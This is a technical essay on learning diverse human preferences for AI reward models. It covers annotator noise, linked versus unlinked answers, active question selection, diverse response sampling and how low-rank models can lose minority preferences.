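Suppose someone picks the briefer of two responses 88% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives this person a leaning of 2 toward brevity, but if their answers are twice as noisy as the model assumes, the leaning is 4. Repeating the question gives a better estimate of the 88% but doesn't distinguish between these two cases. One-bit completion can recover the strength of a preference from inconsistent answers because it assumes the amount of noise is known.

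We can predict one person's choices from the ratio of their preference strength to the noise in their answers, but to compare people or add up their rewards, we need the strength itself. Suppose one response has to serve both Ana, who picks A over B 73% of the time, and Ben, who picks B over A 88% of the time. If their answers are equally noisy, their preference strengths are 1 and 2, and B has the higher total reward. If Ana's answers are three times as noisy as Ben's, her strength is 3 and his is still 2, so A has the higher total, even though the predicted answers are the same in both cases.

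Noise can also change what pooled training learns. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. One type scores the responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. With ordinary noise, pooled training ranks the first response above the second. Doubling the noise reverses that order, even though the scores are the same.

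Most fixes rely on an assumption about how people compare with one another. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) give everyone's weight vector the same length, which assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall. Another fix is to include questions in which one response contains an obvious mistake. If we assume that everyone minds such mistakes equally, anyone who picks the flawed responses more often is answering less carefully.

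Asking people how strongly they feel adds information, but they may use the rating scale differently. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one person who rates three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 and another who rates the same films 7, 8 and 9. Both put the films in the same order, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the first person feels more strongly or just uses more of the scale.

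### Answers without identities

HH and many other datasets do not record which answers came from the same person. Suppose that half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In another population, all six possible orders are equally common. In a third, everyone is indifferent and picks at random. All three produce the same frequencies for every pair:

| Population | A over B | B over C | A over C | Same person picks A over B and B over C |
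|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite camps | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1/2 |
| All six orders | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1/6 |
| Everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1/4 |

Billions of unlinked answers would not separate these populations, but two answers from each of 100 people probably would. About 50 of the 100 would give the combination in the last column if they came from the first population, compared with about 17 from the second and 25 from the third.

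Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what unlinked answers leave open for a single comparison. They code the answers as +1 and −1 and define three quantities:

- μ, the average answer
- τ, persistent disagreement, which is the variance between people's own average answers
- α, the share of responses that would have been "no preference" if the form had allowed it

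Unlinked answers determine only μ. If 70% of answers favour the first response, μ is 0.4, but α could be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ anything from 0 to 0.84 − α. Everyone might be answering partly at random, or people might be firmly split 70–30. Alternatively, 40% of people might want the first response while the other 60% have no preference and split evenly because they must choose one.

These cases call for different responses. A developer might average away random answers, personalise for people who firmly disagree, and ask a better question if most people have no preference. Adding a "no preference" button identifies α. Asking the same people the same question twice identifies τ, through the formula

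```
τ = 2 × (disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers)
```

If two people disagree half the time while one person's repeated answers disagree 20% of the time, τ is 0.6. With 100 people answering twice, the standard error would be about 0.1. The formula assumes the two answers are independent once we know the person. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, they will seem more consistent than they are.

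The questions don't have to be identical if a model connects them. Ge and colleagues assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the text. Suppose half of a population likes brevity and the other half dislikes it equally strongly. Every comparison then splits 50–50, as it would if the population were divided over formality instead. One answer per person therefore can't show what people disagree about, but Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per person identify the full distribution of weights.

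Ge and colleagues' argument starts with questions that vary at random in every direction. Each question is represented by the difference between the two responses' features, with the sign reversed if the person picks the second response. The average of these signed differences over many questions is proportional to that person's weights. If many people answer one question each, the average gives the population's average weights. If they answer two each, multiplying each person's two signed differences and averaging the products also shows which weights vary together. Ge and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this method to recover the rest of the distribution.

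Shirali and colleagues appear to contradict part of this by stating that even the average reward cannot be learned from unlinked answers. The results differ because Ge and colleagues give everyone the same overall strength of preference, while Shirali and colleagues allow it to vary. Suppose 40% of people have a leaning of 5 towards the first response and 60% have a leaning of 1.58 towards the second. The choices split 50–50, and the average leaning is 1.05 towards the first response. If we swap the two responses, the choices still split 50–50, but the average leaning is 1.05 towards the second.

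Annotator identities are therefore valuable, and they are easy to record without names, since a dataset only needs a code that links each person's answers. Shirali and colleagues show that even linking each comparison to one other by the same person allows an approximate correction to pooled training.

### Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models

Unlinked answers might be enough if people fall into a few types, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with two types and at least five responses, how often each response is preferred in every pair determines both types' scores and their shares of the population. The only exceptions are special cases that have zero probability if the parameters are drawn at random.

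Counting the unknowns suggests why five responses are needed. With four responses, each of the two types has three free scores, and the types' shares add one more unknown. That makes seven unknowns but only six pairs, each of which gives one equation. With five responses, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs. Because the equations aren't linear, having enough of them doesn't prove that the solution is unique, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to show that it almost always is.

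This result is much less useful than it sounds. Averaging two Bradley-Terry curves gives a slightly different shape, and that difference reveals the two types only if each type follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The special cases also matter, even though they have zero probability, because populations close to them are nearly impossible to learn. Suppose 51% of people have one set of tastes and 49% have the exact opposite. If everyone has a leaning of 2 in one direction or the other on a comparison, the answers split 50.8% to 49.2%. It would take about 17,000 answers to that comparison just to distinguish this from an even split.

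Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, describe a case that no amount of such data can resolve. There are four responses and two equally common types:

| | Half the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Population 2 | B, A, C, D | A, B, D, C |

Each preference between two responses is equally common in both populations, and so is each ranking of three. The populations differ only in whether people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Half the people in population 1 prefer both A to B and C to D, while nobody in population 2 does. Having the same person compare A with B and C with D reveals this difference.

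Oh and Shah therefore assume that each person answers several comparisons. Their algorithm separates the types using which answers tend to occur together, then finds each type's scores. They prove that it works when the types are different enough and the comparisons link all the responses. For r types of similar size and n responses, the guarantee requires about r^3.5 n³ (log n)⁴ people. For two types and 100 responses, that is about five billion people before including the constant, so the guarantee is far from practical.

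Asking people to choose among more responses also helps. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) studies the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer rankings. It proves that choices among up to four responses identify mixtures of two types, while choices among up to three leave some mixtures undetermined.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that choices among three responses are enough to identify how preferences vary across a population when rewards are weighted sums of known features. Suppose half of a population likes length and half dislikes it, with equal strength. Every pair of responses splits 50–50, however strongly people feel. But if people choose among a short, a medium and a long response, with lengths of −1,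 0 and 1, the medium one's share depends on how strongly they feel. It gets 33% if nobody cares about length, 24% if the weights are +1 and −1, and 5% if they are +3 and −3.

This is consistent with Oh and Shah's example, in which each type can give each response any score. Chidambaram and colleagues instead assume that known features determine the scores and that the responses vary enough in those features. A three-way choice also contains two linked comparisons, because the same person prefers the favourite to both of the others. The three-way choices in the paper's subtitle, "The Necessity of Ternary Preferences", are necessary only when each person gives a single answer. A dataset that links several ordinary comparisons to each person already has much of the same information.

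### When people choose what to answer

Completion methods usually assume that whether a cell is empty does not depend on the value it would have held. Fang and colleagues point out that most Bradley-Terry theory makes a similar assumption. The assumption often fails when people choose what to ask or rate.

Suppose 50 people would rate a chatbot's poems 5 out of 5 and another 50 would rate them 1, so the average is 3. If people who like the poems have a 90% chance of asking for one and rating it, and the others have a 10% chance, we get about 45 ratings of 5 and five ratings of 1, which average 4.6. The average would still be about 4.6 with a million people. Reweighting corrects this by dividing each rating's weight by the probability that we observe it. The 45 high ratings then count as 45/0.9 = 50 and the five low ones as 5/0.1 = 50, which brings the average back to 3.

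This problem occurs in real recommender data. *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) used data from Yahoo! music listeners who had rated both songs they chose and songs picked at random. Low ratings were much more common for the random songs. Models that allowed the chance of a rating being observed to depend on its value predicted the ratings of random songs better than models that assumed ratings were missing at random.

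Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied reweighting to matrix factorisation and improved predictions for randomly chosen items, both on the Yahoo! data and on coat ratings they collected themselves. They used a small sample of the random ratings to estimate each rating's chance of appearing in the Yahoo! data. Estimating these chances from self-chosen ratings alone requires further assumptions, so the usual fix is to assign at least some questions at random. Reweighting also can't correct for ratings that had no chance of appearing, as when people who dislike poems never ask for one.

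Preference data for language models has the same weakness. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that prompts are unrelated to people's preferences, which is reasonable when researchers assign the prompts, but PRISM's participants wrote their own. If the people who ask about religion want different things from a chatbot than other people do, researchers can't learn from PRISM how the others would judge answers about religion.

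PRISM also lets people's ratings affect what they see next, because the model with the top-rated reply continues the conversation. This effect is easier to account for than people's choice of topic. The rule is known and the dataset records the ratings, but it doesn't record why someone chose to ask about a topic such as religion.

### Groups with no comparisons in common

In an extreme case of missing answers, two groups answer entirely different questions. Suppose Eva and Finn judge only a comparison about code, while Gita and Hugo judge only one about stories. A positive leaning means that someone prefers the shorter response:

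| | Code | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | 1 | ? |
| Finn | −1 | ? |
| Gita | ? | 1 |
| Hugo | ? | −1 |

Eva's and Gita's missing leanings are both 1 if people who like short code also like short stories, and both −1 if those people prefer long stories. Both completions have rank one and fit every answer. Recruiting thousands more people for each group wouldn't help, because we can always reverse the signs of one group's user weights and of its component without changing any filled cell.

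At higher ranks, each group's components can be mixed separately, which leaves r² numbers undetermined for tables of rank r. Connecting two tables of rank six would therefore take at least 36 exact answers from people who cross between the groups, or many more real clicks. The same problem can affect one person's scores. If Ana compares only A with B and C with D, we can't tell how A compares with C. Oh and Shah note that we can't estimate the relative strength of items unless a chain of comparisons connects them.

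Models that work from the text get around this by assuming, for example, that one basis function measures brevity in both code and stories, so Eva's answer about code also predicts her answer about stories. This may be right, but we can't test it with data in which nobody has answered both kinds of question. In PRISM, every link between one participant's preferences and another's depends on an assumption of this kind.

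### When there is no stable preference

Each of these repairs assumes that the person has a preference to recover. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this also happens when people judge AI responses. They separate four kinds of answer:

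- **Non-attitudes**, where someone has no preference and clicks because the form requires it.
- **Constructed preferences**, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant at the time.
- **Measurement artefacts**, such as misread questions.
- **Genuine preferences**, which tend to stay the same over time and when the wording changes.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM participants who had rated nearly identical prompts and responses more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. They classified 44 of these inconsistent cases in which the text and the model were identical, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and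 then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for methods that learn from comparisons. The 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so the proportion of non-attitudes among them is not a good estimate for PRISM as a whole. Participants also rated competing replies side by side, so a reply's score could rise from 50 to 100 because the other replies on the screen were worse, even if the participant still preferred the same one. Researchers would need to repeat the whole comparison to measure how stable choices are.

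In PluriHarms, the paper's other dataset, people rate how harmful prompts are. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

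Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards permissive judgements. Part of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness could come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering out inconsistent raters might also remove people who really are more permissive but less certain. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

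A better model of noise might solve the problem for non-attitudes, which are answers with no preference behind them. These don't correlate with a person's other answers, so with enough data a low-rank model gives them little weight. Constructed preferences are harder to handle because the same influences can affect many answers. If some people tend to pick whichever response appears first, and the order is always the same, the model could learn this habit as a component of taste. Researchers can separate the habit from taste by randomising the order and recording it.

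Repeated questions also show how accurately a reward model could predict people's choices. If people reverse 20% of their choices when they see the same comparison again, and everyone is equally consistent, each person makes their usual choice about 89% of the time, so no reward model could predict individual choices more accurately than that.

Annotators can answer consistently and still understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer this way for months, and a low-rank model fitted to their answers would have a real and stable component that separates them. Researchers couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the two want different things from a chatbot or only read the word differently, so they would have to ask the annotators what they meant.

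## Choosing which questions to ask

Some of these gaps exist because of which questions people happened to answer, and developers can partly control that. They make three separate choices:

- which comparison a new user sees next
- which annotators judge which comparisons, while the model is still learning its shared components
- which responses appear in a comparison at all

Active querying saves a new user time by choosing questions whose answers are expected to reveal the most about their preferences. It can't add a preference component that the model lacks. Whether the model learns a component depends on whom developers ask during training and on whether the responses shown to them differ in ways people care about.

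### A new user's next question

PReF asks a new user about the comparison that its model can predict least reliably, given the answers so far. After a random first question, Shenfeld and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. Fit the user's weights to the answers, with a penalty β on large weights.
2. Compute the curvature matrix H, which measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from their best values:

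```
H = Σ over questions asked of p(1 − p) φφᵀ + βI
```

3. For each candidate comparison, compute the uncertainty √(φᵀH⁻¹φ).
4. Ask the candidate with the largest uncertainty.

Here φ lists the differences between the two responses on each basis reward function, p is the fitted probability that the user picks the first response, and I is the identity matrix. Where H is large, even a small change in the weights would contradict the answers, so only a narrow range of weights remains plausible. The uncertainty is proportional to the largest error in the predicted leaning that the plausible weights allow, and the constant is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice.

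Suppose a model has two basis functions, brevity and warmth, and β is 0.1. A new user has answered two questions in which one response was briefer by 1 and both were equally warm. The user picked the briefer response once and the longer one once, so the fitted weights are zero, p is 50% and p(1 − p) is 0.25. The matrix is

```
H = 0.25 × diag(1, 0) + 0.25 × diag(1, 0) + 0.1 × diag(1, 1)
  = diag(0.6, 0.1)
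```

The uncertainty is √(1/0.6) = 1.29 for another question about brevity and √(1/0.1) = 3.16 for one about warmth, so PReF asks about warmth. Whatever the answer, the uncertainty about warmth then falls to about 2.06, which is still above 1.29, so the next question is also about warmth.

Doubling the difference between two responses doubles the uncertainty, so the theory limits the length of φ to 1. PReF can also have a language model write a new pair, with one response pushed in the least certain direction and the other in the opposite direction.

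The rule measures uncertainty about the leaning, which can differ from uncertainty about the answer. Suppose two candidates have the same uncertainty, 3.16, but the fitted leaning is 0 for one and 3 for the other. For the second candidate, the predicted probability p that the user picks the first response is 95%, so the answer will probably teach us little. D-optimal design, a standard alternative, shrinks the volume of plausible weights as fast as possible. It scores each candidate by its squared uncertainty times p(1 − p), which gives 2.5 for the first and 0.45 for the second.

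Neither rule accounts for what the user will ask the chatbot later. If none of those prompts involves warmth, learning the user's preference about it is wasted effort. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each question by how much its answer should reveal about the answers to a chosen set of target questions. It stops asking when the best remaining score falls below a set fraction of the score of the user's first question, so some users get fewer questions than others.

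### How many questions this saves

In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The test was probably easier because GPT-4o simulated all the users. The basis functions came from other users simulated by the same model, so they were likely to cover the new users' preferences. The researchers also put 15 chosen questions to 28 volunteers, but nobody received random questions for comparison.

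CAPE, a later system from LoRe's first author, saved much less. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it asks users directly about criteria such as humour or formal definitions, instead of showing them pairs of responses. CAPE learns from complete profiles which criteria tend to go together. For example, it may ask about formal definitions next if a user rejects a conversational tone, or about humour if the user wants one.

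With simulated users, five chosen questions did about as well as six random ones. The learned correlations mattered far more than the choice of questions, because without them CAPE's results stayed close to those of the average profile no matter how many questions it asked. On a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is a response based on the user's true profile, giving everyone the average profile scored about 75 with no questions, and CAPE scored 81 after five.

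Xu and colleagues tested their rule on the recorded answers of 848 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey. The rule stopped after an average of eight of the 131 available questions. Those questions gave 94% of the improvement in accuracy that came from using all of a person's answers, and two questions gave 70%. The survey contains many related questions, so one answer about religion probably predicts several others.

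Using all of a person's answers improved the model of values only modestly, raising its accuracy on held-out answers from 73% with population data alone to 79%. On a second survey of 858 Americans, the rule selected roughly eight of 33 questions and kept 62% of the improvement.

A standard adaptive questionnaire kept at most 42% of the improvement on the World Values Survey. But it also treats people as differing along a single trait and uses a different method to predict their answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from choosing better questions.

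*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in a related task, repeatedly tuning language models on judgements of their own latest responses. The selection rule picked the prompts on which a model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in implied reward. It was no better than random selection at producing preferred responses, and each round took about 20 times as long. In some runs, however, it prevented Gemma-2B, a small model, from losing general ability.

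This is weak evidence about new users, because the judgements came from other models and were pooled for training. The rule also favoured pairs that the model already separated clearly, while PReF selects pairs whose outcome it can't predict. Still, together with CAPE's result, it suggests that PReF's reduction of more than half in the number of questions may not be typical.

If the saving is small, a fixed questionnaire may be good enough. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) shows every user the same set of fewer than 100 questions, each with several responses. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire and proposes features on which the responses differ, and the method fits one weight per feature for each user. Developers can check all the responses in advance, and users' answers can stay on their own devices. If users agree to share their answers, the answers all fall in the same columns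 of the preference table, which is what completion needs.

### What recommender systems learned from interviewing new users

This problem arose much earlier in film recommendation, when a new member had not yet rated anything. Asking about films that divide opinion helps only if people have seen them, and the most divisive film may be one that hardly anybody has seen.

Suppose one film splits its viewers evenly between like and dislike but only 2% of people have seen it, while another splits its viewers 70–30 and 60% have seen it. A rating gives 1 bit of information for the first film and 0.88 bits for the second. Because people who haven't seen a film can't rate it, the expected information from asking is 0.02 bits for the first and 0.53 bits for the second. Choosing a question therefore requires balancing how informative a rating would be against the chance of getting one.

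In 2011, Golbandi, Koren and Lempel arranged the interview as a decision tree. Each question led to one of three further questions, depending on whether the person liked the film, disliked it or didn't know it. They counted not knowing a film as an answer because it also gives some information about a person's taste.

Users may not care about the difference between two chatbot responses they are asked to compare. Each of CAPE's simulated users cared about two to four of the 15 or more available criteria. Bose and colleagues also trained a language model to ask questions by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for the final response. In one medical task, the model asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions. The users answered four of every five of its questions by saying they had no strong preference, but the model didn't adapt its questions.

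### Asking more of annotators who don't fit

During training, developers can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. Krishnamurthy and Singh (2013), in *Low-Rank Matrix and Tensor Completion via Adaptive Sampling*, give a simple method for tables whose cells contain exact numbers. Applied to annotators, it works as follows:

1. Start with no components and choose a few test comparisons at random.
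2. Ask the next annotator for their leanings on the test comparisons.
3. If some weighted sum of the known components matches those leanings exactly, use it to fill in the rest of the annotator's row.
4. If none does, ask the annotator about every comparison, add their row as a new component, and choose new test comparisons.

At rank six, only six people answer every comparison. With 1,000 annotators and 10,000 comparisons, those six give 60,000 answers. The others could in principle give just seven each, six to fit their weights and one to check the fit. That makes 66,958 answers in total, slightly more than the table's 65,964 unknowns. But the proven guarantee requires about 4,600 test comparisons per person for 95% confidence, even when the components are spread evenly over the comparisons.

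The adaptive method's main advantage is finding tastes that few people share. *On the Power of Adaptivity in Matrix Completion and Approximation* (Krishnamurthy and Singh, 2014) proves that any method that fixes its questions in advance can need almost the entire table when a component is concentrated in a few people. The adaptive method avoids this. If 20 of 1,000 annotators share an unusual taste, the method asks every question of the first one who fails the test, and can then fill in the other 19 rows from a few answers each.

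Adaptive sampling can still miss a taste that affects only a few comparisons. Krishnamurthy and Singh point out that adaptive methods can't reliably find the single non-zero cell in Candès and Recht's example either. If a taste affects 4% of comparisons, a random test of 15 comparisons has only a 46% chance of including an affected one. The published algorithm keeps the same test until it finds a new component, so a test that misses the taste for one of the 20 people who share it misses it for all of them. Giving each person a different random test would reduce the chance of missing it in all 20 to about five in a million.

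Real answers are clicks, so nobody's answers fit the current components perfectly. For noisy tables, Krishnamurthy and Singh work in rounds. They estimate how much of each person's row the current components leave unexplained, then choose people to question in full, with a higher chance of choosing those with a larger unexplained part. With human annotators, this would also select people who click carelessly. Repeating some questions could help distinguish them from people with unusual preferences, because careless annotators would contradict themselves more often. Hardly anyone will answer 10,000 questions, so developers would have to settle for a few hundred more answers from each person who fits poorly.

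Other methods choose the annotator and the item together. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats this as a problem of experimental design in which annotators differ in reliability and expertise. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses D-optimal design to pick the most informative comparisons and the most suitable experts to judge them. This makes sense if annotators differ in knowledge, but if they differ in taste, a method that sends each comparison to the most suitable judge might never collect the other annotators' preferences.

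*Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) addresses the concern that majority votes exclude minority opinions. Its method selects which annotators to ask, and it is evaluated on how well the trained model represents individuals and minorities in judgements about hate speech, moral values and safety. *ACTOR* (2023) describes a model with a separate output for each annotator and uses it to select both the text and the person to label it. This reduced the cost of annotation while still modelling individual views. These tasks involve labelling texts rather than comparing responses, but both kinds of task require choosing whom to ask.

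### Responses that differ enough to reveal a preference

No choice of question or annotator helps if the available responses are too similar. In the example with brevity and warmth, a comparison whose responses differ by 1 in warmth adds 0.25 to the matrix H. If they differ by only 0.1, it adds 0.0025, so it takes 100 such comparisons to learn as much.

Zhang and colleagues investigated this problem before collecting Community Alignment. In their example, someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a response that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every response offered is secular, their choices can't reveal this difference.

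They looked at two dimensions that political scientists use to describe how values vary around the world. One contrasts traditional and religious values with secular ones. The other contrasts concern for economic and physical security, known as survival values, with self-expression. In their survey of 15,000 people, each country had many people in every combination of the two. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expression values. The models' positions covered only 41% of the range that people's positions did.

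Most preference datasets sample each response independently, so they inherit this bias. Sets of four responses from one model included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and at least one response reflecting survival values 30% of the time. If each response had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a set would need 23 responses to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one.

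Zhang and colleagues had a model write four responses at once, with an instruction to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The method reached 60%, and the figure for survival values rose to 53%.

One experiment tested whether negatively correlated responses help training. A GPT-4o judge chose the responses to PRISM prompts that best reflected a particular value, and models were then tuned on those choices. When the responses were sampled independently, including PRISM's originals from 21 models, the tuned models barely moved towards the value. When they were negatively correlated responses from a single model, the tuned models beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time.

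The experiment shows that the usual comparisons contained too little information about these values, whoever judged them. Because the same judge chose the training responses and scored the results, it doesn't show that people would like the tuned models better.

Community Alignment uses negatively correlated sampling. Annotators chose among four responses at each turn of a conversation. In the first turn, three responses came from this sampling method and the fourth was a model's default answer. Many annotators received some of the same opening prompts, which provides the overlap that PRISM lacks, and annotators wrote the other opening prompts themselves. The typical annotator had 26 conversations, and annotators explained their choices in writing for 44% of the comparisons. They came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages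 other than English.

Even so, the responses vary only in the ways the language model generates when told to be diverse, so any value outside that range will still be missing.

### Preferences outside the learned components

A serious limitation of active querying is that it doesn't look for preferences outside the model's existing components. PReF's rule selects questions based on uncertainty about a person's weights on those components. If the person cares about something else, the model treats its effects on their choices as noise.

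Suppose the model has only two components, brevity and warmth. Ivan doesn't care about either, but he has a weight of 2 on humour. PReF shows him pairs that differ in brevity or warmth, and if the two responses are equally funny, he picks at random. After 20 questions on each component, the fitted weights are close to zero and the uncertainty has fallen from 3.16 to about 0.44. The fit now implies, with fairly high confidence, that Ivan has no preferences. When one response is funnier by 1, the model predicts a 50% chance that he picks it, but the true figure is 88%. More questions of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty further without correcting this prediction.

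If warm responses also tend to be funnier, Ivan will often pick the warmer one and the model will give him a positive weight on warmth. It may then send him warm responses with no jokes.

This may have happened to a group of PReF's volunteers who were almost indifferent between personalised and ordinary responses. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that PReF's small set of attributes may not have covered what those people wanted. CAPE's tests couldn't reveal the problem, because Bose and colleagues removed criteria that fewer than three users cared about and gave the model only the 15 most relevant of the rest.

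Developers could check how well the model fits each person, as Krishnamurthy and Singh's method does. Xu and colleagues propose using a similar measure to identify people with unusual values and ask them more questions, although they haven't tested this. The measure would work well when the model makes confident predictions that turn out wrong. For example, if the model predicts 15 new choices with 88% confidence each, about 13 predictions should be correct. If only eight were, that would be a clear sign that the model fits that person poorly.

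Ivan would pass this check because the model predicts 50% for every question and his answers split evenly, as they would if he had no preferences. Repeating questions would distinguish him from someone with no preferences, but only if some of the repeated pairs differ in humour. On pairs that differ in humour by 1, Ivan would give the same answer twice 79% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who is indifferent.

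Mixing in random questions makes such pairs more likely to appear, with little loss of information. By PReF's figures, a random question provides about 15/40 as much information as a chosen one, so making three of 15 questions random loses about as much as dropping two chosen questions. By CAPE's figures, the loss is about half a chosen question. Three random answers alone won't reveal Ivan's sense of humour. But if many users answer random questions from a shared set, the choices of people who like humour will tend to differ from the model's predictions in the same way, and a new component can be fitted to that pattern. This mainly benefits later users. A taste that few people share would need far more random answers, and one that the responses never express would stay hidden.

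The most direct solution is to ask people to explain their choices. After a single comparison, Ivan might write "the second one made me laugh", which would help developers identify what is missing more than dozens of clicks would. Before any new user arrives, a language model could sort the written reasons in Community Alignment, and developers could look for common ones that no existing component predicts.

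However, people don't always know why they chose something, and writing takes longer than clicking. Developers also have to turn a reason into a score before the model can use it. For example, they could have a language model rate how funny each response is and add that rating as a basis function. They would then have to show Ivan comparisons between responses that differ in humour, because they know from his remark that he likes humour but not how much of it he would give up for brevity or warmth.

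## How a low-rank model can lose minority preferences

A model may have no component for humour even if its training data included funny responses and people who liked them. Low-rank methods keep the components that explain most of the variation in the preference table, and a taste that few people share explains little of it.

### Ninety people and ten

Suppose 90 people care about 20 comparisons, and ten other people care about five different ones:

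| | Comparisons 1–20 | Comparisons 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 people | 1 | 0 |
| 10 people | 0 | 1 |

This table of leanings has rank two, with one component for each group. Because the groups care about different comparisons, each component's singular value is

```
strength of leaning × √(number of people × number of comparisons)
```

The singular values are √(90 × 20) = 42.4 for the 90 and √(10 × 5) = 7.1 for the ten. Their squares are 1,800 and 50, so the best rank-one table keeps 1,800/1,850 of the variance, or 97.3%. It reproduces every leaning of the 90 exactly and sets every leaning of the ten to zero.

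Average accuracy hardly changes. Across all the cells where someone has a preference, the rank-one model predicts 72.5% of choices correctly, compared with 73.1% for a perfect model. The model would keep the ten's component instead of the majority's only if the ten had leanings more than six times as strong or cared about more than 180 comparisons.

Methods that don't fix the rank can also lose minority preferences. If one-bit completion reduced both singular values by 7.1, it would weaken the majority's leanings by 17% and erase those of the ten in the minority.

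A second component would solve the problem here, but only because the 90 agree with one another. Suppose the 90 also split evenly, with leanings of +1 and −1, on each of five other subjects with 20 comparisons each. If the splits are unrelated, each adds a component with a singular value of about 42, and the ten's component becomes the seventh largest. A model with six components, the number Shenfeld and colleagues chose for PReF, would represent all the majority's disagreements and still predict nothing about the ten.

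Noise would also hide the small component. If everyone in the original example answers each comparison once, coded as +1 or −1, the two singular values shrink to about 20 and 3.3, while noise alone produces singular values up to about 15.

### Opposed and separate minorities

The ten are a separate minority because they care about things the majority doesn't, whereas an opposed minority cares about the same things but wants the opposite. If the ten instead had leanings of −1 on comparisons 1 to 20, the whole table would have rank one. The model could represent everyone exactly by giving the 90 a weight of 1 and the ten a weight of −1. The ten's answers would also help to estimate the shared component.

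Low-rank models improve most on pooled models in this case. A pooled model would predict that each of the ten picks the majority's favourite 68% of the time, but they actually pick it 27% of the time.

The improvement depends on allowing negative weights, which LoRe doesn't. With one basis function, LoRe is a pooled model. It would need a second basis function that scores responses in reverse, which leaves one fewer for other tastes.

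Many real minorities probably fall between these two cases. For example, someone may want recipes to be clear and accurate, like everyone else, but also to follow religious dietary rules. Suppose the ten share the majority's leanings on comparisons 1 to 20 and also have leanings of 1 on the other five. The best rank-one table then gives everyone a leaning of about 0.1 on those five. The model still predicts most of the ten's choices well, so the error could be hard to see even in their individual accuracy scores.

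A group can be at risk even if it isn't small. *Towards a Fairer Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) describes experiments in which principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps a table's strongest components, reconstructed one education group's data much less accurately than another's, even when the groups were similar in size. The people most at risk are those whose preferences can't be built from the components needed for other people's preferences, especially if they care about few comparisons or have weak preferences.

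### Results from recommender systems

In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) prove a general version of the block example. They define a majority-minority table as one where users and items each divide into two groups and no user is interested in the other group's items. The majority's weakest component must have a larger singular value than the minority's strongest. If the recommender's cut-off falls between these two values, every majority user gets their favourite item and every minority user gets a popular item they have no interest in.

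The condition on singular values is strict, because a large majority usually has some weak components of its own, and a cut-off would then remove some of both groups' preferences. Fedorova and colleagues also measure retained variation by summing the singular values without squaring them, which gives 86% for the block example instead of 97.3%. The choice of measure doesn't affect the theorem, because the cut-off applies to each singular value separately.

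Minority preferences can also be lost when the table has empty cells. If the recommender hasn't seen any of the minority's positive ratings for their own items, the lowest-rank table with the most zeros predicts that nobody wants those items. In one of the paper's examples, this happens when only two of 100 ratings are unseen. Other completions may fit the observed ratings equally well, so a different algorithm could avoid this outcome.

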